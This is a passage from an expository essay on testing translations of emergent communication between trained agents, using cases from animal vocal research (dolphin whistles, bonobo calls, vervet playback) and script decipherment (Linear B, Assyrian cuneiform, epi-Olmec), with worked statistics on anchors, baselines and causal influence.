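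The Sarasota team has also found whistles that several dolphins share. *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types* (2025) reports 22 types, including NSWA, produced by at least 25 dolphins, and NSWB, produced by at least 35. The suggested meaning of NSWB is a query about something unexpected. Kemeny (2025), in *Do these Florida dolphins have a language?*, describes an occasion that fits this reading. The team played the signature whistles of two closely bonded males who were swimming together, and heard NSWB in reply.

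The evidence for the meaning of NSWB is weaker than the evidence for the signature whistles. A microphone on the forehead identifies the caller directly, but researchers have to judge whether something seemed "unexpected" to a dolphin. The incidents that suggested this reading cannot also confirm it. The team is now testing it by playing the whistles to free-swimming dolphins, and Sayigh does not expect a uniform response to any of them.

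### A checklist for bonobo calls

In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) used context to assign meanings to a whole repertoire of bonobo calls. The New York Times (2025) reports that Berthet recorded 400 hours of audio in a Congolese reserve, including 567 single calls and 425 pairs, and completed a 336-item checklist for every call. The items included nearby events and what the caller was doing. In ScienceAlert's *Bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech*, Berthet says she also noted what the caller and its audience started, continued and stopped doing in the next two minutes. If callers always set off after a particular call, it probably means "I will travel".

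This produced rough meanings for seven common calls, such as "I would like to…" for the peep and "let's stay together" for the whistle. Berthet and colleagues then placed calls and pairs of calls on a map, with those used in similar contexts close together. They identified four pairs whose meaning was related to the meanings of their parts. In three of these, one call seemed to modify the other, as "bad" modifies "dancer" in "bad dancer".

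In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language of bonobos has characteristics that were previously thought to be …*, the psychologist Klaus Zuberbühler objected that the researchers had only inferred meaning from context and had no direct information about it. He thinks someone will eventually have to ask the bonobos whether they agree with the dictionary.

Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, found a more immediate problem in the statistics. The data they reanalysed had 735 observations of 30 bonobos, with only 5 to 18 examples of each kind of pair. They replaced every checklist answer with a coin toss and repeated the published test on 10,000 such datasets. They expected a sound test to find a special pair in about 5 percent of the datasets, but the published test found one in 34.5 percent, and in 84.3 percent when they kept the gaps in the original data.

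Wartel and colleagues also shuffled the call labels in the real data and measured how well the contexts separated the call types. In 26 percent of the shuffles, the separation was at least as good as with the true labels. Their results badly weaken the evidence for the pairs, but they don't show that the calls are meaningless. The shuffling test covers the whole checklist at once, so a real link between one call and one item could go undetected among hundreds of irrelevant items.

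A long checklist also produces false anchors. If a call is unrelated to all 336 items and an investigator tests each item at the usual 5 percent level, about 17 will still appear to be related to the call (336 × 0.05 = 16.8).

Even when an anchor's meaning is well established, it may hold only for the community it came from. *Cross-population variation in usage of a call combination* compares how two bonobo populations use a whistle followed by high hoots. The whistle always came first in both populations, but the contexts differed. At Kokolopori, where Berthet worked, bonobos made 22 of 42 such calls on arriving at a fruiting tree. At LuiKotale, the most common context was resting, with 20 of about 50 calls. Separately trained agents can differ far more than this, so their anchors need to come from the same trained pair as the messages being translated.

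### Building anchors for agents

The first step is to log the sender's situation. The log should contain the input the sender received, which may be less than the investigator knows about the scene, and anything else the message could depend on, such as the distractors, earlier messages and the sender's memory. In Kottur and colleagues' protocol, a symbol's meaning changed with the question, so an anchor without the question would be useless. Since a log can easily hold more variables than Berthet's checklist, the investigator should decide which features to test before looking at the messages.

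The next step is to build controlled situations that differ in one feature. In an ordinary log, red objects may usually be circles, which makes it hard to tell a message about colour from one about shape. With the sender from the running example, the investigator can present each object 100 times and count how often it sends K:

| | Circle | Square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | about 90 | about 90 |
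| Blue | about 10 | about 10 |

Changing only the colour makes a large difference, but changing only the shape makes none. The investigator should make each change from more than one starting point. In the matching code, the two digits are the same for a circle and different for a square. Changing a red circle to a red square therefore changes the second digit from 0 to 1, but changing a blue circle to a blue square changes it from 1 to 0. Someone who tested only red objects would wrongly conclude that a 1 in second place means "square".

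Controlled situations should resemble those the agents met in training. Otherwise the sender may produce messages it never normally uses, and the receiver may not understand them. If an audit calls for unusual situations, the results from those should be kept separate from the rest.

The investigator then gives some of the anchors to the translator and holds out the rest for testing. Repeats of one situation should stay together in the split, as should all messages from one conversation. Otherwise the translator will have seen near-copies of the test messages. Even then, a translator can score well from memory if the same messages keep recurring, as most did in Levy and colleagues' picture games, so it helps to hold out every occurrence of some messages. For example, with the four messages 1256, 1278, 3456 and 3478, the translator could learn from the first three and be tested on the fourth.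 It can work out 3478 if it has found the two-symbol units, but not if it has only memorized whole messages.

Test anchors become training data once an investigator uses them to choose among translators, so the chosen translator's score on them tends to be too high. Suppose 20 translators are each right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated errors. On 50 anchors, the best of the 20 will typically score about 90 percent by luck. The investigator needs new anchors to measure the chosen translator's accuracy.

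Rare messages need deliberate coverage because a random sample can easily miss them. A message that makes up 1 percent of the traffic has a 60 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The investigator can search the log for rare messages, or rerun the agents in situations likely to produce them, and set a minimum number of anchors for each. An overall score should then weight each message by its normal frequency, since rare messages will be more common in the test than in real use. The separate scores still matter because the overall score can hide poor translation of rare messages. If a translator is right for 95 percent of ordinary messages and 40 percent of a rare kind that makes up 1 percent of the traffic, its weighted score is still over 94 percent.

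### Same situation, different message

A log entry is weaker evidence of what a message means than a bilingual decree. The priests ordered three versions of one text, whereas an agent and a person in the same situation may choose to mention different things. Their messages can both be true of the situation without meaning the same thing. A picture's caption is a poor reference translation for the same reason.

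Suppose that red and blue objects are equally common, but 90 percent of red objects are circles and 90 percent of blue ones are squares. The sender reports colour with K and M, as before. A person plays the same game and always names the shape. When the sender sends K, the person facing the same object says "circle" with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

An investigator who treats these pairs as parallel data will translate K as "circle" and find that this translation fits 82 percent of them. It will fit held-out pairs from the same log just as often, so testing on them won't reveal the mistake. If the investigator makes all four objects equally common, the translation fits 50 percent of the pairs.

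The logged situation should therefore be treated as evidence about K's meaning, not as its translation. Even when the sender is known to have seen a red circle and sent K, it is an assumption that K means what a person would say about a red circle. To avoid this assumption, the investigator can compare all the situations in which the agent sends K with all those in which people use the proposed English, as in the belief matching of Andreas and colleagues.

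### Scoring the test anchors

Anchors need a scoring rule before anyone sees the translations. One simple rule is the state-guessing test that Andreas and colleagues used. A judge sees only the English translation and two situations that differ in one feature, then guesses which situation the message came from. If the judge is right for 46 of 50 test anchors, the translation scores 92 percent.

A different set of 50 would probably give a slightly different score. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, is

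( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share (0.92), n is the number of anchors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.890 ± 0.078, or about 81 to 97 percent. If the investigator repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the translator's true success rate. With 184 right out of 200, the share is the same but the interval narrows to about 87 to 95 percent. Small groups give much wider intervals, and even 5 right out of 5 gives a lower limit of only 57 percent.

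The formula assumes the anchors are independent. If the 50 anchors came from five conversations of ten messages each, one misunderstood topic could cause several errors. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of messages per conversation and r is the correlation between results within a conversation. With k = 10 and r = 0.3, the 50 anchors count as only about 14 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 67 to 98 percent. The same problem arises in bonobo data when many calls come from a few animals.

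A score should also be compared with the best that any translation could achieve. In the running example, suppose every pair of situations differs only in colour. A judge who reads "probably red" will choose the red object and be right nine times in ten, because the sender also uses K for some blue objects. A perfect translation would therefore be expected to score 45 out of 50, and the extra point in a score of 46 is due to chance.

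The translation "a red circle" would do just as well on those pairs. To catch the invented shape, the test must include pairs that differ only in shape, and the judge must be allowed to answer "can't tell", which is the right answer for "probably red". A judge who reads "a red circle" will always choose the circle and be wrong about half the time.

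## Predict messages and actions not used in the translation

Anchors test a translation where the investigator already knows the answer. A faithful translation should also work on material that nobody had examined when the translator was finished. The translation must be fixed in advance and must make sense of this material better than a stated baseline, which is the score someone could reach without the translation. Decipherers have long asked that a reading fixed in advance make sense of new texts, but they have seldom stated a baseline, so they have argued for years about whether a new text confirmed or refuted a reading.

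### The tripod tablet

Ventris's sound values for Linear B started from his guess that some of Kober's word sets named Cretan towns. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970) is a first-hand account of what happened next, written by Ventris's collaborator. In November 1952 the two men finished an article that gave values for 65 signs, seven of them tentative, and a set of spelling rules. One rule was that scribes left out l, m, n, r and s before another consonant or at the end of a word, so *khalkos* (bronze) became *ka-ko*.

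The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had meanwhile dug up more tablets at Pylos, but nobody examined them carefully until the spring of 1953. In May he tried Ventris's values on some of them and sent him a copy of one, an inventory of vessels. Its entries combine words, a picture and a number:

| Picture | Number | Word, by Ventris's values | Greek meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-legged cauldron | 2 | *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods |
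| Three-legged cauldron | 1 | *ti-ri-po* | tripod |
| Vessel with four handles | 1 | *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared |
| Vessel with three handles | 1 | *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared |
| Vessel without handles | 1 | *a-no-we* | earless |

Greeks called the handles of a pot its ears. Early Greek also had a special ending for two of a thing, the final *-e* in *ti-ri-po-de*. Blegen asked in his letter whether coincidence was ruled out.

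Part of the match doesn't depend on sound values. The same two signs begin the word beside the three-legged vessels and the word beside the three-handled one, so anyone could have guessed that they meant "three". Under Ventris's sound values, which he had worked out without seeing this tablet, the two signs also sounded like *tri*, the Greek for "three".

Chadwick calls the odds against such a match by accident astronomical, but a rough estimate puts them lower. Suppose the spelling rules were so loose that one random string in five could pass for a Greek word part that suited the picture. "Three", "four", "foot" and "ear" would then all fit by luck once in 5⁴ = 625 tries. Blegen also picked this tablet because it was interesting. If he had tried ten comparable tablets, the chance that at least one would fit this well would rise to about 1 in 63. That is still small, and later finds made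 luck less likely. In 1955 Chadwick discovered a fragment in the Iraklion museum that completed a tablet with pictures of horse-like animals. Under the decipherment, the words on the fragment read *i-qo* and *o-no*, horses and asses. Cambridge Faculty of Classics' *The Ventris-Chadwick Correspondence* describes both this join and the tripod tablet as dramatic confirmations.

### Beattie's objections

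A. J. Beattie, the professor of Greek at Edinburgh, attacked the decipherment in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (Beattie, 1956). His objections would be fair to raise about any translation of agent messages.

He suspected circular reasoning, because readers could not tell which words Ventris had used to set the values. The words that made good sense might be the ones Ventris had put in. Chadwick admits that the 1952 article was partly to blame, because it left out the undeciphered grid and blurred the order of discovery. Chadwick answers with a puzzle. A coded English message contains the nouns XYZ and ZYX, the verbs XY and ZY, and the adjectives XYYZ and YZZ. If X, Y and Z are G, O and D, the words are god, dog, go, do, good and odd. Swapping G and D still gives real nouns and verbs but turns the adjectives into "doog" and "ogg". Wrong values produce nonsense elsewhere,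 so it doesn't matter which word the solver began with. Ventris also could not have based his values on the tripod tablet, because he had not seen it when he set them.

Beattie also thought the spelling rules were too loose. One sign could stand for as many as 70 syllables, which seems to give a three-sign word 70³ = 343,000 readings. According to *PY Ta 641*, an account of the tripod tablet, he attributed the match between the tablet's reading and its pictures to chance and these loose rules. Chadwick replies that choosing a syllable for one sign rules out many choices for the next, and that the result must be a real word. The classicist Douglas Young made the same complaint as a joke, claiming that the rules turned the names of a group of scholars into those of Greek gods. Palaima (2017) applied the rules to Young's own name and got *do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*, which is not a god's name. The names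 of five other critics did not become gods' names either.

Some words also made no sense. Chadwick replies that at least 65 percent of the words with usable context are proper names, which no dictionary would explain. Two details on the tripod tablet don't fit the translation. One entry uses the ending for a pair beside a single vessel, which Chadwick attributes to a scribe who was already thinking of the next entry. The other is the word *di-pa*, which has an i where the later Greek *depas* has an e. Chadwick's explanations are reasonable, but he supplied them after seeing the result. Even if a strict scorer counted both details as misses, the tablet would still be strong evidence.

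### Four sealed translations

If there are no pictures to compare with the words, investigators can compare translators with each other. In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London his sealed translation of a long cuneiform inscription of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser I. Many people distrusted the system that Edward Hincks and Henry Rawlinson had developed for reading Assyrian, because it gave some signs different values in different places. Rawlinson was about to publish his own translation, and Talbot argued that a later translation that agreed with it would prove little, since doubters would attribute the agreement to Rawlinson's authority.

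The Society asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Jules Oppert for sealed translations of the same inscription, and a committee compared all four, including Talbot's, in May. Rawlinson translated the whole text and Talbot all but the obscure passages. Hincks had time for 28 of its 54 paragraphs. Oppert translated 21, working from an inferior copy and writing in English instead of French.

The translations agreed on the general sense of nearly every paragraph: campaigns, temples, hunting, and curses on anyone who defaced the inscription. Three of them covered a list of 39 countries and gave almost identical names. Most of the numbers matched. The differences were in the details:

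- Where Rawlinson had the king hunting wild buffaloes, Hincks had wild elephants, and Talbot left the Assyrian word *amsi* untranslated.
- Rawlinson's "subjugator of the rebellious" was Talbot's "conqueror of unbelievers".
- Rawlinson called one god Vul and Talbot called him Yem.
- In one paragraph Rawlinson read 27 and Talbot 25.
- They disagreed completely about another paragraph, which Rawlinson had marked as very difficult.

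Torres Torres, a historian of the trial, dates the official acceptance of the decipherment to 29 May 1857 and concludes that the comparison showed that the method was correct. But two of the examiners, the dean of St Paul's and the historian George Grote, certified only that the translations agreed and declined to judge how the decipherers had obtained their sign values.

They were right to be cautious. The trial did answer the objection that the system let readers extract whatever they liked, because four people working apart would then have produced four different stories. But all four used much the same sign values, as another examiner noted about the list of countries, so an error in those values would have appeared in every translation and looked like agreement. The matching numbers are weaker evidence still, because Assyrian scribes wrote numbers with numerals, which can be read without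 knowing the sound values.

### The Isthmian mask

The Isthmian script of southern Mexico, also called epi-Olmec, survives in only a handful of legible texts. The longest, on a stone slab from La Mojarra, has roughly 400 signs. In *A decipherment of Epi-Olmec hieroglyphic writing* (1993), Justeson and Kaufman read the script as pre-proto-Zoquean, an ancestor of four languages that people in the region still speak.

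One test of this reading came from the same slab, when museum staff preparing it for display noticed a worn column of signs on one side. Justeson and Kaufman (1997), in *A Newly Discovered Column in the Hieroglyphic Text on La Mojarra Stela*, identified most of the signs at night under artificial light. Using the values they had already assigned to the signs, they read a text about a ruler who could turn himself into an animal. Schuster (1997) reports in *Epi-Olmec Decipherment* that Kaufman told *Archaeology* magazine this amounted to a proof.

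In *Language of the Olmecs*, a 1999 mailing-list post under the name ECOLING, the linguist Lloyd Anderson gave two reasons to doubt it. First, the column was so worn that Justeson and Kaufman had resolved unclear signs by assuming they were ones already known from the front. Second, the phrases in the column resembled phrases that several investigators had already identified from repetition alone, without assuming any language. Anderson was in effect asking for a better baseline, since someone with no idea what the signs meant could have predicted much of the pattern.

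Stephen Houston and Michael Coe ran a more independent test using a stone mask in a private collection. Its inscription has about 101 glyphs, 25 of them new to the script (Mesoweb, 2004). When they applied the published values to this text, the result was "a nonsensical pattern", Houston said in BYU News' *Mesoamerican relic provides new clues to mysterious ancient writing system*, and Coe concluded that the script remained undeciphered.

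Justeson did not accept this. Pérez de Lara and Justeson (2006), in *Photographic Documentation of Monuments with Epi-Olmec Script/Imagery*, welcomed the mask as the second-longest known text and still treated the writing as epi-Olmec. In *John Justeson discusses the presence of writing scripts among people in Mesoamerica*, he still identifies the language as pre-proto-Zoquean and says that the mask has no bearing on the archaic features that distinguish the language from later Zoquean. His point about archaic features doesn't answer the broader charge of nonsense.

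The mask is evidence against the decipherment, but weaker evidence than the verdict suggests. Nobody had values for the 25 new signs, so even a correct decipherment would have left gaps. If those signs made up a quarter of the text and were spread evenly, only about a third of four-sign words would be free of them (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Unlike at Pylos, there were no pictures of the things named to help settle whether a reading made sense. The testers were not neutral. Justeson and Kaufman had tested their own work, and Houston said in *BYU archaeologist helps disprove scholars' deciphering claims* (Rice, 2004) that he had already found it flimsy. The two pairs had not agreed beforehand on how to score a reading. Specialists remain divided, and *Yet Another "Decipherment" of the Isthmian Writing System* (Vonk, 2020) has since read the same texts as an unrelated language.

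### Programs tested on solved scripts

Instead of waiting for a new text, a researcher can try a decipherment method on a script whose solution is known. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, did this with Linear B. Their program receives one list of words in the lost script and another in a related known language, and it has to pair words with a common origin. It repeats two steps:

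1. A neural network learns to spell out the Greek counterpart of a Linear B word, using the current pairs as examples.
2. A second procedure compares the network's spellings with the real Greek words and chooses new pairs. It uses each word at most once and keeps the total number of letter changes as low as possible.

The program starts with every pairing equally likely, and better pairs gradually produce better spellings. When all 919 Linear B words had a partner in the Greek list, it paired 84.7 percent correctly. In a more realistic test, the Greek list held only 455 names of places, people and gods, so about half the Linear B words had no partner. The program found 67.3 percent of the true pairs, or about 306. Picking a name at random would be right about once in 455 tries.

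However, the researchers supplied much that Ventris had to discover. They gave the program the related language, Greek, and the boundaries of each word. Both lists came from a modern lexicon of deciphered words, from which the researchers had removed uncertain translations, so every Greek name on the list did occur in Linear B. They also adjusted the program to expect about two Greek letters per sign. The program's performance depended heavily on assumptions like these. On Ugaritic, an ancient relative of Hebrew, it scored 65.9 percent, but only 0 without its preference for keeping sounds in order and 8.6 percent without the pairing step. The 67.3 percent is therefore an estimate of how well the method works when its assumptions hold, and there is no assurance that they hold for an unknown script.

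In *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020) removed two of these aids. Their program accepts texts without reliable word divisions and estimates which known language is closest. It identified the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic, where the answer is known. They then applied it to Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain, and found no strong evidence for the old idea that it is related to Basque. This negative result is informative because the same measure had worked on the solved cases. The program handles only alphabetic scripts, so it can't be used on Linear B.

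### Running the test on agents

The investigator first freezes the translator by saving a copy of it, along with any glossary, the rules for turning its English into predictions, the scoring rule and the baseline. The record should also list every message used to build the translator, which is the information Beattie lacked. Any later repair creates a new translator, which needs testing on fresh messages, just as a translator chosen by its anchor scores needs new anchors. Fresh messages are easy to get from agents, which can play another thousand games overnight. By contrast, Pérez de Lara and Justeson expect a new epi-Olmec text every 10 to 20 years.

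A predictor, who may be a person or a language model, then reads the English without seeing the original messages or the log. Three predictions are useful:

| Prediction | What the predictor gets | Baseline to beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sender's hidden situation | The English, and whatever the receiver could already see | The best guess without the message |
| The receiver's action | The English, and the options open to the receiver | The best guess from the options and the receiver's habits |
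| The next message | The English of the conversation so far, and the glossary | The best guess from the sequence of untranslated symbols |

The first is the state-guessing test of 2017 applied to fresh games. The second can give a different score, even for the same messages. Suppose the receiver in the running example must choose between a red object and a blue one, and always picks red on K. A predictor who reads "probably red" will identify the sender's target nine times in ten, but will predict the receiver's choice every time, because the receiver picks red even when the sender has used K for a blue object. The investigator should score the second kind of prediction against the receiver's actual choice, even when that choice was wrong.

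The next message can be predictable even without a translation. If a sender repeats its last symbol 89 percent of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 89 percent of the time without knowing what any symbol means. A translation that helps someone predict 85 percent of messages has added nothing. In the running example, the targets are drawn independently, so no translation of past messages can help someone predict the next one correctly more than half the time. The investigator could instead give the predictor the next target and ask for the message. Someone who knows that K means "probably red" should predict K for a red square and be right nine times in ten.

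Counting right and wrong answers treats "probably red" and "red" alike, because both lead to the same guess. Asking for probabilities separates them. The usual penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what turned out to be true. For message K, the average penalties are:

| Probability given to a red target | Average penalty (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5, ignoring the message | 0.693 |
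| 0.9, from "probably red" | 0.325 |
| 0.95, from "red" | 0.346 |
| 0.99, from "certainly red" | 0.470 |

The difference between "red" and "probably red" is 0.02 nats, the same as the divergence calculated for "red" under the belief criterion. Over many predictions, this penalty measures how far the beliefs implied by a translation are from the right ones, even if the investigator doesn't know the sender's exact probabilities.

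### Separate translators and a known code

At least two translators should work independently on the same new messages. Each should mark doubtful passages before they compare results, as translators did in 1857. If they disagree mainly in those passages, they can judge fairly well where they are likely to be wrong.

Agreement between translators is stronger evidence when the translators are more independent. Suppose two of them answer yes-or-no questions about each message, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and their shared answers will be right 94 percent of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If they share all their errors, they will always agree but still be right only 80 percent of the time. Two copies of one language model, or two models trained on the same captions, are closer to the second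 case. It is better to give the translators different halves of the log and different methods, such as concept matching for one and belief matching for the other.

The investigator should also run the whole method on a code whose meaning is known. An artificial protocol is enough if it has a similar number of symbols, a similar message length and as much data as the real one. The translator should get only the help that would be available with the real protocol. For instance, a word list containing exactly the right concepts would make the test too easy, much as the lexicon did for Linear B.

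Testing a translation method on one known code isn't enough if that code is simpler than the protocol under study. Concept matching translates the plain code for the four objects perfectly but can fail on the matching code, so testing it only on the plain code would make it look far more reliable than it is. Testing on several codes, including some whose symbols depend on their neighbours, shows which structures the method can recover. If it fails on a known code of the same type as the protocol, its translation of the protocol deserves little trust, even if it is fluent.

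### How many correct predictions are enough

Suppose a translation leads to 15 correct answers out of 20 two-way predictions. The probability of getting at least k right out of n by a baseline that is right with probability p is

P = Σ [ n! / ( i! (n − i)! ) ] · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

For coin-flipping, p is 0.5. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, 21,700 contain at least 15 right answers, so P is about 0.02. A score of 15 is much weaker evidence for the translation if one of the two answers is correct 70 percent of the time. A predictor who always gives that answer, without reading the translation, has p = 0.7 and would score at least 15 in about two tests out of five (P = 0.42).

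| Correct out of 20 | Probability by coin-flipping | Probability if the commonest answer is right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 or more | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 17 or more | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 18 or more | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

Against the stronger baseline, the translation needs 18 correct answers to pass the usual 5 percent level. If the translation is better than the baseline, a larger test makes the difference easier to detect. With 225 right out of 300, the success rate is still 75 percent, but the probability of scoring at least that well under the 70 percent baseline falls to about 0.03. These figures assume independent predictions, so messages from one conversation need the same correction as anchors.

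With agents, the investigator can often lower the baseline instead by choosing test situations in which both answers are equally common. Always giving the same answer is then right only half the time, so 15 out of 20 is good evidence again. The investigator should still report accuracy at the normal frequencies, because accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to how often a reader of everyday traffic will be right.

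The investigator also has to say in advance which prediction is the main test. If a useless translation faces 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Reporting only the success would be selective in the way Blegen was when he picked out an interesting tablet, but without the further tablets that made up for his choice.

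## Change the messages and watch the receiver

Predictions from a log can be right for the wrong reason, because a log only records which things happened together. If every red object in training was a circle and every blue one was a square, "probably red" and "probably a circle" fit K equally well. The investigator can distinguish them by showing the sender a blue circle and checking whether it sends K.

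The receiver needs a separate test, in which the investigator sends it K and offers it a blue circle and a red square. The result may not match the sender's, because a sender that goes by colour and a receiver that goes by shape would have won just as many training games as a pair that agreed.

A message and an action in a log may also have a common cause. Suppose an agent sends a certain message whenever there is a wall ahead, and its partner then turns left. The message may have caused the turn, or the partner may have seen the wall. To find out which, the investigator has to change the message and leave the wall where it is.

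### Check that the receiver uses the channel

It helps to find out whether the messages have any effect before translating them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening, which people tend to confuse. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiving agent's behaviour.

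Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a simple game. In each round, both agents saw two new, randomly filled tables showing what each would earn for every combination of actions. The agents took turns sending one symbol, then acted simultaneously. Their messages looked informative, because an agent's symbol helped to predict its own next action. To test whether the symbol also affected the partner's action, the researchers substituted every other possible symbol and checked whether the partner chose differently. They also trained new pairs, replacing their messages with random ones before delivery.

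| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information in a message about its sender's next action (nats) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The same, in pairs trained with scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The same, with separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Games in which changing the message had almost no effect | 89% | 98% | 99.9% |

The messages were just as informative when nobody could receive them, because the agents were designed with one network feeding both the choice of action and the choice of symbol. As that network learned to sort situations by the best action, the symbols became sorted too. The information was also redundant, since the partner could predict the action about as well from the tables.

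Someone could have translated these symbols as "I am about to take the first action" and predicted the sender's behaviour better than chance. The translation would satisfy the belief criterion to that extent, but it would mislead anyone who read it as part of a conversation.

Later papers keep the distinction but disagree about what counts as listening. A review, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), repeats the warning that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement and adds stricter versions. *Emergent Language* (2024) counts a receiver as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. By that definition, a receiver may have listened even if its action doesn't change.

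Lowe and colleagues measure listening by the causal influence of a message. For one fixed situation, it is

C = Σ p(m) · p(a | m) · ln( p(a | m) / p(a) )

Here p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a when the investigator inserts message m, p(m) is the weight of that message, and p(a) is the overall probability of the action. Lowe and colleagues weight messages by how likely the sender is to send them. Equal weights better show the effect of messages that are rare in that situation. For example, a receiver might have to choose between a red and a blue object, and always pick red on K and blue on M. With K and M weighted equally, the influence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If both objects are red, the influence is 0.

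The investigator should calculate C separately for each situation before averaging. Suppose the log records the receiver's choices as "left" and "right", and the red object is on the left half the time. Over the whole log, the receiver chooses "left" in half the games with K and half the games with M, so the messages and actions look unrelated even though the receiver obeyed every message.

### How to cut the channel

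Lowe and colleagues advise against testing a channel between trained agents by replacing every message with zeros and seeing whether the agents do worse, because neural networks can fail on any input unlike those they trained on.

This can make a channel seem essential when it carries no information. Suppose a receiver sees a number x, evenly spread between −1 and 1, and should go left if x is above 0. The sender always sends the number 1, which conveys nothing. During training, the receiver happens to learn the rule "go left if x plus the message is above 1". If the investigator now sets the message to 0, the receiver never goes left and its success falls from 100 to 50 percent.

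Shuffling the messages between games avoids this error. Every message the receiver gets is then a normal one, but it belongs to another game. In the case just described, success would stay at 100 percent because all the messages are the same. With K and M, the receiver's success in choosing between red and blue would fall from 90 to 50 percent, the right result for a channel that matters. (Wu and colleagues' swaps between unrelated questions are the same test for language models.)

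Lowe and colleagues also recommend training new agents with and without a channel and comparing their rewards. A higher reward with the channel is good evidence that this kind of agent communicates, but it is little evidence about particular messages from an existing pair. The lack of a gain doesn't rule out communication, because agents without a channel may find another way to coordinate.

If the investigator can inspect the receiver's network and finds that all the weights on the message input are zero, the message can't affect the receiver. Nonzero weights don't show that the message has an effect, since in Lowe and colleagues' games the weights on ignored messages were about as large as those on the tables of rewards.

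### Success on random noise

A receiver can depend on a message without using it the way a translation suggests. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues in two versions. In one, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so a message about one beaver had to work for another.

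The experimenters then tested the trained agents on pairs of random-noise pseudo-images, which contained no nameable objects. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. Agents trained on identical photographs succeeded 95 percent of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87 percent. When the experimenters swapped the target and distractor, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99 percent of the pairs, which suggests that the sender was comparing the two inputs rather than naming one of them.

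This is a serious problem for a translation that turns each symbol into the name of an object, but it doesn't quite refute it, because a network might recognize objects in photographs and fall back on cruder comparisons when an image contains none. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore also examined how the agents represented the photographs. In the same-photograph game, the similarities between pictures were almost the same for the sender and the receiver (a correlation of 0.98), but they matched the similarities in the image-recognition network that supplied the agents' input much less well (0.33). In the agents' representations, two photographs of avocados became dissimilar, while photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone became very similar.

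The symbols could more plausibly stand for concepts in the version with different photographs. Its agents won 83 percent of their games, so their symbols must have carried information about something that photographs of one kind of thing tend to share. That could be the kind of thing itself, or a colour or background that usually goes with it.

*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) identifies a limit on such findings. The agents in these experiments usually receive features from a fixed, pre-trained image network, so the results show how the code relates to those features but provide little evidence about how an agent's vision and language shape each other. The study therefore varied the agents' visual processing and related the differences to their protocols. Translators should test object names on inputs that keep the proposed object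 and change everything else, as well as on inputs without the object.

### What playback shows about animals

Animal researchers have dealt with the problem of common causes for decades, usually by playback, in which they present a recorded or altered signal to an animal and watch its response. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and listeners escape in different ways. According to SAPIENS, most researchers in the 1970s thought the listeners were reacting to the predator rather than the call. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played the calls from a hidden loudspeaker with no predator present. They reported in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) that the monkeys still ran into trees for leopard alarms, looked up for eagle alarms and looked down for snake alarms.

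A later experiment tested whether calls that sound different can be equivalent to listeners. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes two calls that female vervets give when they meet another group: a long trill called a "wrr", and a "chutter", which is given in harsher encounters. The researchers played one female's wrr repeatedly until a listener stopped responding. The listener then responded just as weakly to the same female's chutter. But after repeated leopard alarms, an eagle alarm from the same caller still produced a strong response. The monkeys were evidently responding to more than a change in sound.

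Playback can also test a signal addressed to one individual. King and Janik (2013), in *Bottlenose dolphins can use learned vocal labels to address each other*, followed wild groups off the east coast of Scotland, recorded a signature whistle and played a copy back to the group. Most copies were synthetic, which removed the features of the owner's voice. The controls were whistles from familiar dolphins in the same population and from unfamiliar dolphins in another. Five judges, who didn't know which whistle the group had heard, decided whether any whistle in the next minute matched it.

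| Whistle played | Trials | Trials with a matching reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of a group member's own signature | 12 | 8 |
| Familiar dolphin | 12 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar dolphin | 10 | 0 |

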